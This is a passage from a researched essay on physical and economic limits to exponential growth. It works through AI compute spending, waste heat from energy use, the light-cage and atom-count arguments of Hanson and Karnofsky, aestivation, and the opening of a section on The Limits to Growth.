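Exponential growth would have to stop much sooner, because energy from several billion light-years away takes billions of years to arrive. Reversible computers might process more information than Krauss and Starkman's limit allows, since their calculation assumes that processing each bit uses as much energy as erasing it. But even processing a trillion times as much information would extend Moore's law by only 80 years.

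Computing can keep increasing after exponential growth ends. *Energy requirements of the singularity* calculates that the information stored by a civilization expanding at the speed of light could grow at most as the fourth power of time. At that limit, the growth rate is 4/t, which is 4% a year after a century and 0.4% a year after a thousand years.

### Money runs out first

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to the Financial Times. World output is roughly $120 trillion, or 165 times as much. If their spending kept growing 77% a year, it would reach that level in ln 165 / ln 1.77, or about nine years. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster, about fourfold a year, to an annual rate of almost $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At this pace, Anthropic would spend as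 much as today's world output in less than six years. Spending growth therefore has to slow within a decade, long before computers reach any of the physical limits.

The large companies are already running short of cash from their own businesses. Capital spending at the four companies and Oracle has been growing by about 70% a year, and their operating cash by 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. If these trends continued, spending would exceed operating cash in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026). Companies can borrow or sell shares to cover the difference, and Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity.

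Financial analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off soon. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying almost flat until 2030. This forecast deserves little weight, because analysts recently underestimated spending by a wide margin. Their consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion to $730 billion between January and July, according to The Next Web.

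Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) argues from Anthropic's experience that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in AI compute. That is plausible for the next few years, because investment in computing infrastructure made up only 1.4% of US output in early 2026, even after doubling from its earlier share. But that share could double only about six more times before it took up the whole economy.

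Training compute would grow much more slowly if growth in spending slowed. Suppose that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, the pace of Moore's law. Fivefold annual growth in training compute then requires about 3.5 times as much spending every year. If spending could grow only 5% a year, roughly in line with the economy, training compute would grow by about 50% a year instead of 400%. Growth would still be exponential, but its rate would already have peaked.

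### Can AI scaling continue to 2030?

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across many US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
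| Delays within the computer | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The delays matter because training consists of many sequential steps, and signals take time to pass through the chips at each step. Processing more data at once makes better use of each step, but only up to a point.

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. Electricity would become scarce first, followed by chips. A run of this size would use 400 times as much compute as the one for Grok 4, a model released in 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year, companies would reach this size in 2029.

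In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found that exponential growth would probably continue until 2030. It identified the most credible reasons for a slowdown as a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. Both analyses are mainly about what is feasible, and the 2024 one leaves open whether companies will pay for this growth, though spending since then has made that more likely. After 2030, the trend is much harder to sustain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so producing chips even faster would require dramatic changes in the economy. The leading AI companies could keep growing for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of AI computing in 2025.

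### How much room is left?

By a rough calculation, conventional chips could still improve enough to allow a single training run of about 10^34 FLOP, or 25 million times as much as Grok 4 took. This assumes that chips become free and reach Ho and colleagues' central estimate, and that someone spends 1% of today's world output, or $1.2 trillion, on electricity for the run. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that buys 12 trillion kilowatt-hours, more than a third of the electricity the world now generates in a year.

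Training runs would reach this size in about 11 years if they grew fivefold a year, or in about 49 years at the pace of Moore's law. Exponential growth in computing is therefore likely to end within decades unless reversible computing or another new technology replaces today's chips. With such a technology, growth at the pace of Moore's law could continue for a century or two before approaching Lloyd's limits.

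Even without a new technology, AI systems could become far more powerful than today's. GPT-4, which could solve fairly sophisticated problems, took roughly 10,000 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, which produced only rudimentary text. A 25-million-fold increase is nearly two more jumps of that size, and better software would add further gains. After that, conventional chips would need more energy to do more computing.

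## Energy use and waste heat on Earth

People now use energy of all kinds at an average rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. Much more is available, since sunlight delivers more than 8,000 times as much to the Earth and the oceans hold enough fusion fuel to meet present demand for billions of years. But nearly all the energy people use turns into heat, and releasing more heat makes the planet hotter.

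### How a planet loses heat

When a car burns petrol, most of the energy leaves the engine as heat. The rest moves the car, and friction in the brakes, the tyres and the air soon turns that into heat too. Clean power stations and fusion reactors wouldn't change this, because energy ends up as heat whatever its source.

The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. According to the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of a surface at temperature T radiates

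σT⁴ watts

where σ is 5.67 × 10^−8 and T is in kelvin, which count from absolute zero. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface. It radiates the same amount at 255 kelvin, or −18 °C, which is the temperature a distant observer would measure. Greenhouse gases keep the surface about 33 degrees warmer, at roughly 288 kelvin, or 15 °C.

Human energy use adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, one six-thousandth as much as sunlight adds. This warms the surface by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases people have added to the atmosphere trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025).

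Waste heat becomes a problem only if energy use keeps growing. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko pointed out in 1969 that at the growth rate of the time, presumably around 5% a year, heat from human energy use would be comparable to the heat Earth receives from the Sun in less than two hundred years. The growth rate has more than halved since then, and the same calculation now gives about 400 years.

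### Murphy's boiling Earth

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, gave the best-known version in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), published on Do the Math. He assumed that energy use grows by 2.3% a year because that rate multiplies it by ten every century. He started from 12 TW, his figure for world energy use at the time.

Covering all the land on Earth with 20% efficient solar panels would produce about 7,000 TW. Demand would reach this level after 275 years. Perfectly efficient panels would extend growth to 345 years, and covering the oceans as well would extend it to 400. After 1,350 years, demand would equal the entire output of the Sun. That much power couldn't be generated on Earth, because the Earth is much smaller than the Sun and its surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate it.

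If the energy comes from a source other than sunlight, such as fusion, heat becomes a problem well before that. Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* (2022) adds human heat to the sunlight, uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law to find the temperature, and then adds 33 degrees for greenhouse gases. Starting from 14 TW in 2000, his formula gives these results:

| Year | Human heat (watts per square metre) | Warming from waste heat |
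|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 0.27 | 0.07 °C |
| 2200 | 2.7 | 0.7 °C |
| 2300 | 27 | 7 °C |
| 2400 | 270 | 54 °C |
| 2428 | 520 | 85 °C (water boils) |

For two centuries, waste heat warms the planet by less than the global warming that has already happened. Little more than two centuries after that, the planet is uninhabitable.

Murphy doesn't expect any of this to happen. Do the Math calls the assumptions "deeply flawed" and uses their absurd result to show that growth can't continue at the present rate. The later article argues that growth will slow much earlier because population growth is ending, the fossil fuels that made most past growth possible can't be discovered twice, and energy growth has already been weakening for about fifty years. Murphy thinks energy use is more likely to peak and then decline, perhaps within decades.

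The calculation is a good argument against expecting 2.3% growth to continue indefinitely, but it can't be used to predict when growth will end. World energy use grew by an average of 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, while population grew by about 1.5%, so energy use per person rose by only about 0.6% a year. If it kept rising at this rate while the population stayed constant, total energy use would take nearly 400 years to grow tenfold, compared with a century at 2.3%.

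### Could AI bring the limit much closer?

Robert Nachtrieb of MIT and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin think AI could greatly speed up the growth of energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when demand would reach five limits, using the rule

t = k/r

where t is the time in years and r is the growth rate. For most of the limits, k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present demand, as in the formula for the time until a ceiling. For a fuel that runs out, it depends on total consumption and rises slightly with the growth rate.

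| Limit | k | Years at 1% | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand equals all the sunlight reaching Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 303 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to boiling point | 10 | 1,000 | 333 | 67 |
| Fusion fuel in the oceans runs out | 19–22 | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
| Demand equals the Sun's output | 30.6 | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |
| Expansion to new stars would have to exceed the speed of light | 36–44 | 4,360 | 1,343 | 237 |

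The fusion fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater. It holds more than twenty million times as much energy as the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium together. It would last about 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use, but only 147 years if use grew by 15% a year.

The paper's main claim is that AI could cut the time until the Earth boils from 1,000 years to 67. The 67-year figure is based on all energy use growing 15% a year from the first day, but only data centres' use has been growing this fast. They used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, or 0.3% of the world's energy. Starting from this level, about 360 times lower than total energy use, adds ln 360 / 0.15, or 39 years, so the Earth would boil after 106 years. Even this figure counts all data-centre energy use as AI, although many data centres store files or stream video.

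Nachtrieb and Smith also make a smaller mistake with the temperatures. To get k = 10, they have to start from 255 kelvin, the Earth's temperature as seen from space, and end at 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water at the surface. This counts 33 degrees of warming that the surface already has as if it were still to come. Starting from the actual surface temperature of 288 kelvin lowers k to 9.3, which shortens the 67 years to 62 and the 106 years to 101.

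Nachtrieb and Smith also ran a simulation in which AI's energy use grows by 15% a year and all other energy use by 2%. This avoids the first mistake, but the simulation lets supply keep up with demand until the deuterium runs out in 2200, long after waste heat should have boiled the oceans. At 15% growth, burning the last of the deuterium on Earth would heat the surface to about 7,000 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun.

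Their prediction that AI will use as much electricity as everything else by about 2050 also looks too early. Data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If their use grows by 15% a year and other use grows by 3%, the two would be equal around 2059.

Growth of 15% a year is realistic for the next few years. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that data centres will use 1,000 TWh in 2030, which requires growth of about 15.6% a year. Their electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected increase. The agency tracked 93 data centres built for AI and found that their capacity had grown tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts. When finished, they should reach about 50 gigawatts. Running constantly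 at full capacity, they would use 438 TWh a year, almost as much as all data centres used in 2025.

The heat from 1,000 TWh a year would warm the Earth by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. Local limits matter much sooner. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the grids can supply, and the agency expects some of them won't go ahead. Shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment are also holding back construction.

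A century of 15% annual growth would multiply data centres' energy use about three million times. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could stop this growth, including higher electricity prices, more efficient computers and a shortage of training data. Earth could reach the heat limit within a lifetime if a growth explosion raised all energy use by 15% a year, but the present expansion of data centres is far too small to do that.

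### When would the Earth become uninhabitable?

People would be in serious trouble long before water boiled. The astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam used a simple climate model to find out when waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable. Their model balances the heat arriving at the surface against the heat leaving it:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the strength of the sunlight, A is the share the planet reflects (about 0.3), and Q is human heat per square metre. The constant τ represents the effect of greenhouse gases. If T₀ is the temperature without human heat, the warming is

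ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

Balbi and Lingam chose two warming thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, according to ecological models. At about 42 °C of warming, the upper atmosphere becomes moist and the planet starts losing its water to space.

They conclude that growth of about 1% a year makes a planet uninhabitable in roughly 1,000 years or less. Their clock starts around 1800, when people used about a thirtieth as much energy as now. Starting from today's energy use, the same equation gives these times:

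| Growth in energy use | Years to 6 °C | Years to 42 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 626 | 840 |
| 2% | 315 | 422 |
| 3% | 211 | 283 |
| 30% | 24 | 32 |

The last row uses Davidson's threshold for explosive economic growth. If energy use grew as fast as output during such growth, the oceans would begin to disappear within a human lifetime.

The model probably underestimates the warming. For the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gives 0.36 °C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. But even if the real warming were three times as large as the model's estimate, the planet would reach 6 °C of warming only about 55 years earlier at 2% growth.

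Another of their results seems to contain a mistake. They calculate that a civilization confined to its planet can reach at most 0.85 to 0.9 on a continuous version of the Kardashev scale, where 1 stands for 10,000 TW. But a level of 0.9 is 1,000 TW, which in their own model warms the Earth by only 0.6 °C. They probably measured the limit in multiples of the Earth's sunlight and then treated it as watts per square metre. With the correct units, the maximum for a planet that starts out as cold as life allows is about 1.17, and growth of 1% a year can last about 1,350 years instead of less than 1,000. This doesn't change the conclusion that growth has to end within a very short time compared with the four billion years life has existed.

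Balbi and Lingam describe several ways to avoid overheating:

- **Use sunlight.** The ground would have absorbed most of it anyway, so solar panels add heat only by reflecting less than the surface they cover. With perfectly efficient black panels, people could use about 1,700 times as much energy as today before the Earth warmed by 6 °C, against about 500 times with fusion. Real panels do much worse, because they have to darken more ground for the same power.
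- **Block sunlight.** Particles in the atmosphere or shades in space could compensate for human heat. But once they blocked all the sunlight, nothing would be left to block. At 2% growth, human heat would double in another 35 years and the surface would reach almost 70 °C.
- **Move the Earth.** A wider orbit would also reduce the sunlight. It has the same limit as a shade and is far harder to achieve.
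- **Slow down or stop.** Halving the growth rate doubles the time available. Energy use that levels off below the threshold can continue for as long as the supply lasts.
- **Leave the planet.** People could move the most energy-intensive work into space or onto lifeless worlds, where the heat would do less harm.

Cutting the heat produced per unit of energy tenfold would allow only 116 more years of growth at 2% a year, and even that cut is hard to imagine because almost all energy becomes heat. Growth in energy use on Earth therefore has to slow almost to zero eventually.

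### Can the economy grow without more energy?

A limit on energy would also limit the economy if output couldn't grow without more energy. Economists call growth that needs less and less energy or material "decoupling". Output per unit of energy has been rising by about 1.1% a year worldwide. In Murphy's figures, this improvement and energy growth of roughly 2% a year together give economic growth of about 3%.

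If energy use stopped growing and efficiency, in this broad sense, kept improving at the same rate, output would triple in a century. At today's 3% growth rate, output would rise 19-fold. Sustaining that growth with flat energy use would require efficiency to improve almost three times as fast as it does now.

Murphy thinks even slow growth would have to stop. He first made the argument in a 2012 post on Do the Math, *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, written as a dinner conversation with an economics professor. In the 2022 version, energy and material use stop growing when physical goods make up half of the economy, while output keeps growing by 2.3% a year. All the growth then has to come from things like counselling, art and professional services. Physical goods fall to 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two.

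Food and energy would then be almost free. Murphy finds this absurd because people can't live without them and the supply is fixed, so one rich person could buy all of it and raise the price. He concludes that the share of income people spend on physical goods must stop falling at some point, and that economic growth will then stop too. If the share can't fall below 25%, the economy can at most double after physical growth ends, which would take about 30 years.

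The economist Noah Smith replied on Noahpinion that air is also essential and limited, yet it is free and nobody tries to buy all of it. He added that anyone who tried would drive up the price and probably lose money. Smith is right about the rich buyer, but his comparison with air is weaker, because there is far more air than people need to breathe, while Murphy is describing a world where people want more energy than they can have.

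Robin Hanson found a more serious problem with the argument. In Overcoming Bias' *Murphy on Growth Limits*, he uses a standard formula for how much benefit people get from energy E and everything else N:

U = E^a × N^(1−a)

In a competitive market, people spend a constant share, a, of their income on energy, however large N becomes. If this share is 10% and energy use stays fixed, a tenfold increase in N raises U 7.9-fold, and U can keep growing forever. The price of energy rises along with incomes, so energy never becomes almost free. Murphy's 5% is based on the assumption that physical goods keep their old prices while everything else multiplies, but their prices would rise if they were scarce.

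So a minimum share for energy doesn't by itself stop growth. But Hanson's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1 between energy and everything else. If σ is lower, a fixed energy supply limits output. At σ = 0.5, with energy's share again 10%, output can rise at most tenfold. When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, people spent a larger share of their income on energy, which suggests that σ is below 1 over a few years. It is higher over decades, since people have time to insulate houses and replace cars, but nobody knows whether it reaches 1.

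Murphy's case is stronger where he discusses particular machines. LED lamps are already within a factor of three of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. Once most machines are close to such limits, decoupling depends on people choosing to spend their extra income on things that need little energy.

Writers also disagree about how much decoupling has already happened. The blog Physics of Finance (2012) accepted parts of Smith's criticism but objected that no country had decoupled its economy from energy. That is no longer a fair description, since Britain and Germany now use less energy than in 2000 and produce more. Some of the change comes from importing goods they used to make, as Murphy notes about Switzerland. The world as a whole cannot move production abroad, and its total energy use is still rising.

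In Marginal Revolution's *Dialogue between an economist and a physicist* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen finds both sides of Murphy's conversation highly flawed. He argues that extra energy eventually adds little to wellbeing, so growth can shift to other things. He also argues that over several centuries, an exponential curve of national income describes a very different kind of economy, not a larger version of the present one. These arguments make Murphy's calculation less alarming, but they also make it less clear what 2% growth would mean in 2500.

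Hanson agrees with Murphy that exponential growth must end, but for a different reason. Growth of 4% a year would multiply the value of people's lives by a billion every 529 years. For that to be true, people would have to be willing to give up half of everything they enjoy for a one-in-two-billion chance of living 529 years later. People don't seem to value improvements that much, even if designers have endless time to invent better virtual worlds. Smith also expects growth to end, once people can change their own desires and become completely satisfied.

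Murphy accepts that life could keep improving on a fixed supply of energy, but he prefers to call this "development". Smith replies that economists would call it "growth". Much of the remaining disagreement is about how fast such improvement could be and how long it could last. Physical limits mean that energy use on Earth must peak or level off, but output could probably keep rising for generations afterwards, at a lower rate.

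### How much energy does a singularity need?

A singularity might need more efficient thinking instead of more power. In *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Anders Sandberg writes that nobody knows how much computing it takes to build a superintelligence. The energy needed could be modest if building one mainly takes a few clever insights, or very large if it takes an enormous search through possible designs.

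When he wrote the essay, the world's general-purpose computing capacity was growing by 58% a year, but computers were becoming more efficient almost as quickly, so total energy use for computing barely changed. AI has changed this, because companies are adding AI computing capacity much faster than chips are becoming more energy-efficient.

Intelligence can run on little energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so all 8.3 billion together use less than 0.2 TW, or under 1% of the energy people now consume. If machines could think as efficiently as brains, the Earth could support about 60,000 times as much thinking as humanity does now before waste heat warmed it by 6 °C, and even more if machines were more efficient than brains.

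Efficiency also makes thinking cheaper, and people may respond by buying so much more of it that total energy use rises. Sandberg guesses that intelligence will expand into every available niche and use the resources there as intensively as it can. Such a civilization would eventually use all the energy the Earth can safely handle, however efficient its computers were, and would have to look for more in space.

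## Expansion into space and the speed of light

A civilization that moves its power plants and computers into space no longer heats the Earth with them. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as people now use, enough for power use to grow 2% a year for about 1,500 years. After that, the civilization would need energy from other stars to keep growing, and it can't reach them faster than light.

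### How fast can an expanding civilization grow?

Suppose ships leave Earth in every direction at the speed of light, c, and settlers use everything they reach. After t years, they occupy a sphere with a volume of

V = (4/3)π(ct)³

If stars lie evenly through space, the available energy rises in proportion to this volume. Its growth rate is

(dV/dt) / V = 3/t

| Years of expansion | Growth rate per year | Time to the next doubling | New volume per year (year 100 = 1) |
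|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26 years | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 years | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,600 years | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 260,000 years | 100 million |

The growth rate falls towards zero even though the civilization adds more space every year than it did the year before.

In *Natural Boundaries of Exponential Grow*, a short post to the SL4 mailing list on the singularity, Zielinski (2006) argues that if energy use grows exponentially and the supply grows only as t³, demand must eventually overtake supply. He concludes that technological progress has to slow down, but this depends on his assumption that technology and energy use rise together. A civilization could learn to do more with the same energy, at least until it reached the physical limits of efficiency.

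Even a growth rate of 3/t is too high, because the Milky Way is a disc roughly a thousand light-years thick and the ships soon run out of stars above and below them. From then on, the number of stars within reach grows with the square of time, and the growth rate is 2/t. A comment on Overcoming Bias' *Limits To Growth* describes a civilization that uses up everything inside its sphere and lives only on what it finds at the surface. Its growth rate would also be 2/t.

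### The light cage

In 2002, the engineer Colin McInnes gave the name "light cage limit" to the size at which exponential growth would require expansion faster than light. If resource use grows at a rate g, the volume has to grow at the same rate and the radius r at a third of it. The frontier then moves outwards at gr/3, which reaches the speed of light when

r = 3c/g

Slower ships make the cage smaller in proportion.

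| Growth per year | Limit at the speed of light | Limit at a tenth of that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 light-years | 300 light-years |
| 1% | 300 light-years | 30 light-years |
| 2% | 150 light-years | 15 light-years |
| 30% | 10 light-years | 1 light-year |

The nearest star is just over four light-years away, so ships traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would take over 40 years to get there. Explosive growth of 30% a year would hit the limit before anyone reached another star. Starting from today's energy use and growing at 1% a year, humanity would take over 4,000 years to reach the limit.

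Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) report in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* that McInnes expected one of two extreme outcomes at this point. Either society collapses and the civilization dies out, or its members agree to limit growth to a sustainable level.

The second outcome has a small precedent. Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, describe the Pacific island of Tikopia, whose people kept their population at around 1,300 after their ancestors had cut down much of the forest and depleted the fish. They used abortion and infanticide, and allowed only first-born sons to have children. They also got rid of their pigs, which damaged gardens and ate food that people could have eaten. But everyone on Tikopia could meet in one place, while a message would take 600 years to cross a civilization with a radius of 300 light-years.

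Neither outcome follows from the geometry, though. The civilization can keep sending out ships, and each new colony can grow quickly until it fills its own star system; only the total has to grow more slowly. A crisis is likely if people in the old, crowded interior keep multiplying at 1% a year while no new resources reach them.

Dutil and Dumas make a similar leap. They calculate that 2% annual growth would require the whole output of the Milky Way after 2,729 years, and conclude that a civilization must stop growing within a few hundred years. Their calculation is a good argument against sustained 2% growth, but it doesn't rule out slower growth. The same increase spread over a million years would average about 0.005% a year, which the speed of light allows.

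### Counting atoms

These limits apply to energy and space. In a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson tried to find a limit on the economy itself. He assumed that world output keeps doubling every 15 years. After 10,000 years it would have doubled 667 times and be 10^200 times as large as today. The Milky Way, which contains most of the matter within a million light-years, has only about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support 10^130 economies the size of today's.

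Slower growth only postpones the problem. If output doubled once a century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of 10^3,010.

The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that after only 3,000 years of growth at Hanson's rate, every atom in the galaxy would have to support one person at today's living standard. The economy would have doubled 200 times by then. If it doubled every 15 days, as Hanson thinks it might in a future growth mode, 200 doublings would take just over eight years. Ships could reach only a few of the nearest stars in that time, so such a growth mode would have to end even sooner.

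Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy, made the argument better known in *This Can't Go On*. He starts from growth of 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries. In 8,200 years, that would multiply the economy by 3 × 10^70, or several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. If output doubled every year, it would pass this point within about 250 years, and if it doubled every month, within 20.

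He concludes that today's growth can't be the normal condition of a civilization and must give way to stagnation, an explosion or a collapse. The argument doesn't show which of these will happen, and stagnation could arrive so gradually that nobody would notice a turning point.

### Could value grow without more matter?

An economy produces value, and atoms don't hold a fixed amount of value. The economist Bryan Caplan asked Hanson why growth couldn't continue forever in virtual reality, where everyone could rule a simulated utopia. On Econlib (2009), he imagined a universe containing one person and one excellent virtual reality machine, where whatever the person thinks of happens. He asked why we shouldn't call that living standard infinitely higher than ours.

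Hanson answered with a hypothetical gamble. Suppose someone at bare subsistence can either take today's average world income for certain, which he puts at 20 times subsistence, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive 10^140 times subsistence if every die shows a 1. If the value of income rises with its square root, they should choose the dice. Hanson doesn't believe any experience could be good enough to justify that choice, in a simulation or anywhere else. He also doubts that Caplan's god would have given up half of an ordinary income for an arbitrarily small chance of becoming a god.

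This is a strong reply to "infinitely", but the number of dice depends heavily on using the square root. Economists often assume instead that value rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling is worth the same. Exponential growth in income would then improve life by the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. On this scale, going from subsistence to 10^140 times subsistence is only about 108 times as great an improvement as going from subsistence to today's average, so the person should refuse the gamble unless the chance of winning is at least about 1 in 108. A life that much better would be extraordinary, but it isn't obviously impossible.

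In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky avoids this problem by defining 2% growth as 2% more of whatever is really valuable. He imagines a "perfect year", in which every second is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and gives one to every atom in the galaxy. Growth of 2% a year would reach that level in 9,150 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this makes the date only about 116 years earlier.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each atom's year would have to be 20 billion times as valuable as a perfect year.

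Karnofsky accepts that this isn't a proof. He adds that if people discovered how to arrange matter to create enormous value, they would probably approach the limit quickly instead of improving by 2% a year for thousands of years. This seems right, since beings able to redesign experience would have little reason to keep growing at the twentieth-century rate.

Better arrangements of matter can't provide endless growth in information either. As far as physicists know, a region of limited size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. For something with the mass and radius of the Earth, the maximum is about 10^75 bits. An economy that needed one bit today and 2% more each year would reach that limit after about 8,700 years.

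A finite number of bits also means a finite number of possible arrangements, but nobody knows how valuable the best one is. Hanson allows that designers might create beings capable of far greater ecstasy than humans. So the atoms argument makes thousands of years of steady growth in value very unlikely, but it doesn't set a definite limit on value like the one on energy.

### How much of the universe is within reach?

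Even cubic growth can't continue forever, because the space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. *The expanding universe* (2017) explains that if space expands fast enough, there is a distance beyond which light sent out now will never reach us. Likewise, nothing we send out now would ever reach places beyond that distance.

To find this distance, cosmologists use conformal time, a clock that ticks more slowly as space expands. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) puts conformal time at 46.2 billion years now and 62.9 billion in the infinite future. The difference is 16.7 billion years, so a ship travelling at almost the speed of light could reach only galaxies that are now within 16.7 billion light-years. (Krauss and Starkman used 14 billion, the distance at which galaxies recede faster than light, but light sent today can still catch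 some galaxies slightly beyond it.)

This sphere contains about 5% of the volume of the observable universe and, by a rough calculation, 4 × 10^78 atoms of ordinary matter, several hundred million times as many as the Milky Way. Even if people could reach all of this matter immediately, it would let 2% growth continue for only about 1,000 years beyond Karnofsky's 8,200.

At the speed of light, covering 85% of the sphere would take roughly 50 billion years. Each year of delay at the start would put only about one part in 5.6 billion of the volume out of reach. All these figures depend on dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeping a constant density. If that density changes, the reachable region could be larger or smaller.

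The settlers wouldn't remain one civilization, because the expansion of space eventually makes communication between distant regions impossible (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković 2017, *That is not dead which can eternal lie*). Expanding far beyond our own supercluster of galaxies gains people little if what they value depends on sharing knowledge, but it could still be worthwhile if they care about the number of happy lives, wherever those are lived.

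### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues also propose that a civilization might gather resources and then stop using them, which they call aestivation, the zoological term for sleeping through a hot summer.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, called Landauer's limit, is proportional to temperature. The radiation left over from the Big Bang, which fills all of space, is now at about 3 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, the universe will reach its final temperature of 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin. One joule could then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can today.

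Using a refrigerator now wouldn't give the same advantage as waiting, because pumping heat out into warmer surroundings takes energy. Even reversible computers would gain from waiting, because they can't avoid every erasure. A civilization that wants as much computation as possible should therefore expand early, secure its matter and then sleep. Its members could switch themselves off so the wait would seem to take no time.

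A plan to stay dormant and save resources for later requires very good coordination, since any group that woke early could spend what the others were saving. Such dormancy is one possible explanation for why we see no aliens.

The physicist Charles Bennett, who showed how reversible computers could work, thinks the aestivation hypothesis gets the thermodynamics wrong. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that the basic resource is negentropy rather than energy. Negentropy is the gap between a system's present disorder and its maximum possible disorder. One bit of it can erase one bit of error at any temperature.

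For example, an ideal heat engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power a machine that erases bits and puts the resulting disorder into the colder object. The engine can run until both objects are at the same temperature. No heat goes into the background radiation, so the civilization loses nothing by doing this now. Today's universe is full of such temperature differences, above all between hot stars and cold space.

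Waiting pays only after a civilization has used up every difference within its own matter. If that matter has heat capacity C and temperature R, and the background has temperature T, the number of bits it can still erase is

N = C/(k ln 2) × (R/T − 1 − ln(R/T))

where k is Boltzmann's constant. For matter at 300 kelvin, the part in brackets is about 105 today and 10^32 at the final temperature of the universe. The enormous gain is therefore real, but it applies only to the leftovers.

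Even then, the civilization could enclose some of the background radiation in insulated containers and use it as another cold object. It would have no reason to go dormant until it controlled all the matter it could reach. The cooling of the universe therefore gives it a reason to keep expanding.

The objection seems to rule out waiting as a way to get more computation in the present universe. Bennett and colleagues are less sure about the far future, when imperfect insulation and thinning radiation might eliminate the advantage of waiting. A civilization could still choose to stop for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

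### Slower growth in a larger civilization

On Earth, the percentage growth of world output has already fallen while the amount added each year has risen. Output grew by about half a trillion dollars a year in the 1960s and by about two trillion in the 2010s, in 1990 dollars, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. In space, these two measures could diverge much further. If Karnofsky's limit is roughly right, growth of 2% a year can last at most 8,200 years. Expansion at the speed of light could continue for tens of billions of years, with percentage growth highest near the beginning and total size greatest near the end.

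After a civilization has expanded at the speed of light for 300 years, the resources within its reach grow by less than 1% a year. If its population grows faster than that, each person's share shrinks. Hanson expects economic growth to fall below the fastest possible population growth within a million years, and thinks this will eventually lower incomes.

His prediction assumes that populations grow whenever they can, which isn't true of people today. But large families may eventually outnumber small ones, and digital minds could copy themselves in far less time than it takes to raise a child. An expanding civilization might therefore need lasting limits on reproduction to stay rich, even with billions of years of growth ahead of it.

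## The Limits to Growth model and its forecast of decline this century

Waste heat, chip physics and the speed of light leave room for decades or centuries of further growth. In 1972, Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expected growth to end much sooner. They built a computer model called World3 and published its results in *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, which is an international group of scientists, officials and business people. In most of the model's runs, population and industry grow until sometime in the twenty-first century and then collapse.

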